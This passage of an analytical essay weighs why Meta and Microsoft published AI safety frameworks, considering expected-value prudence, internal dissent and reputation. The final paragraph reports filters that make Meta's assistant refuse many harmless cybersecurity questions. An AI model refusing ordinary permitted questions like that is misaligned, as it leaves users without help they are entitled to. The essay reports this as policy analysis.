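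A leader who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely still has good reason to prepare for it. If a company put the chance of a $10 trillion disaster at one in 10,000, the expected harm would be $1 billion, far more than a safety team costs. Airlines tell passengers that flying is safe but also train their crews for crashes. This reasoning is the most natural explanation of Smith's position, since he thought superintelligence was years away but wanted safety brakes anyway. It also fits Zuckerberg's preference for "normal guardrails". It doesn't fit the claim that catastrophic scenarios are science fiction, because a company that thought they couldn't happen would have no reason to set thresholds for them.

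Disagreement inside the company explains LeCun's stance best, since there is no sign that he helped write the framework Meta published while he worked there. Other employees disagreed with their company in the opposite direction. Improve the News' *Employees at Meta, OpenAI, Google Sign Letter* reported that some Meta employees joined employees of OpenAI and Google in signing a letter in favour of SB 1047, the bill that Meta opposed. At Microsoft, Scott and Horvitz signed the statement on extinction in the same month that the company's chief economist advised governments to wait for real harm. Internal disagreement explains Zuckerberg's stance much less well, because he controls Meta and could have the framework rewritten if he thought it was nonsense.

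The remaining explanation is reputation. A published framework reassures customers and gives executives something to show governments, and both companies issued their first versions just before the Paris summit. The Center for AI Policy called Meta's admission that some models might be too dangerous to release "a refreshing concession", given how hard the company had promoted open source. But a company that cared only about its image would make promises that sound strict and rarely apply. Meta's first threshold fits that description because it covered only models that would "uniquely enable" a disaster.

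Concern for reputation doesn't easily explain safeguards that annoy customers and win little praise, such as the filters that make Meta's assistant refuse many harmless cybersecurity questions. Someone at the company evidently thought the danger was serious enough to justify the annoyance, or feared that a regulator would think so. A better test would be a case where one of the frameworks requires a company to hold back a model it badly wants to sell, but neither Meta nor Microsoft has announced one yet.
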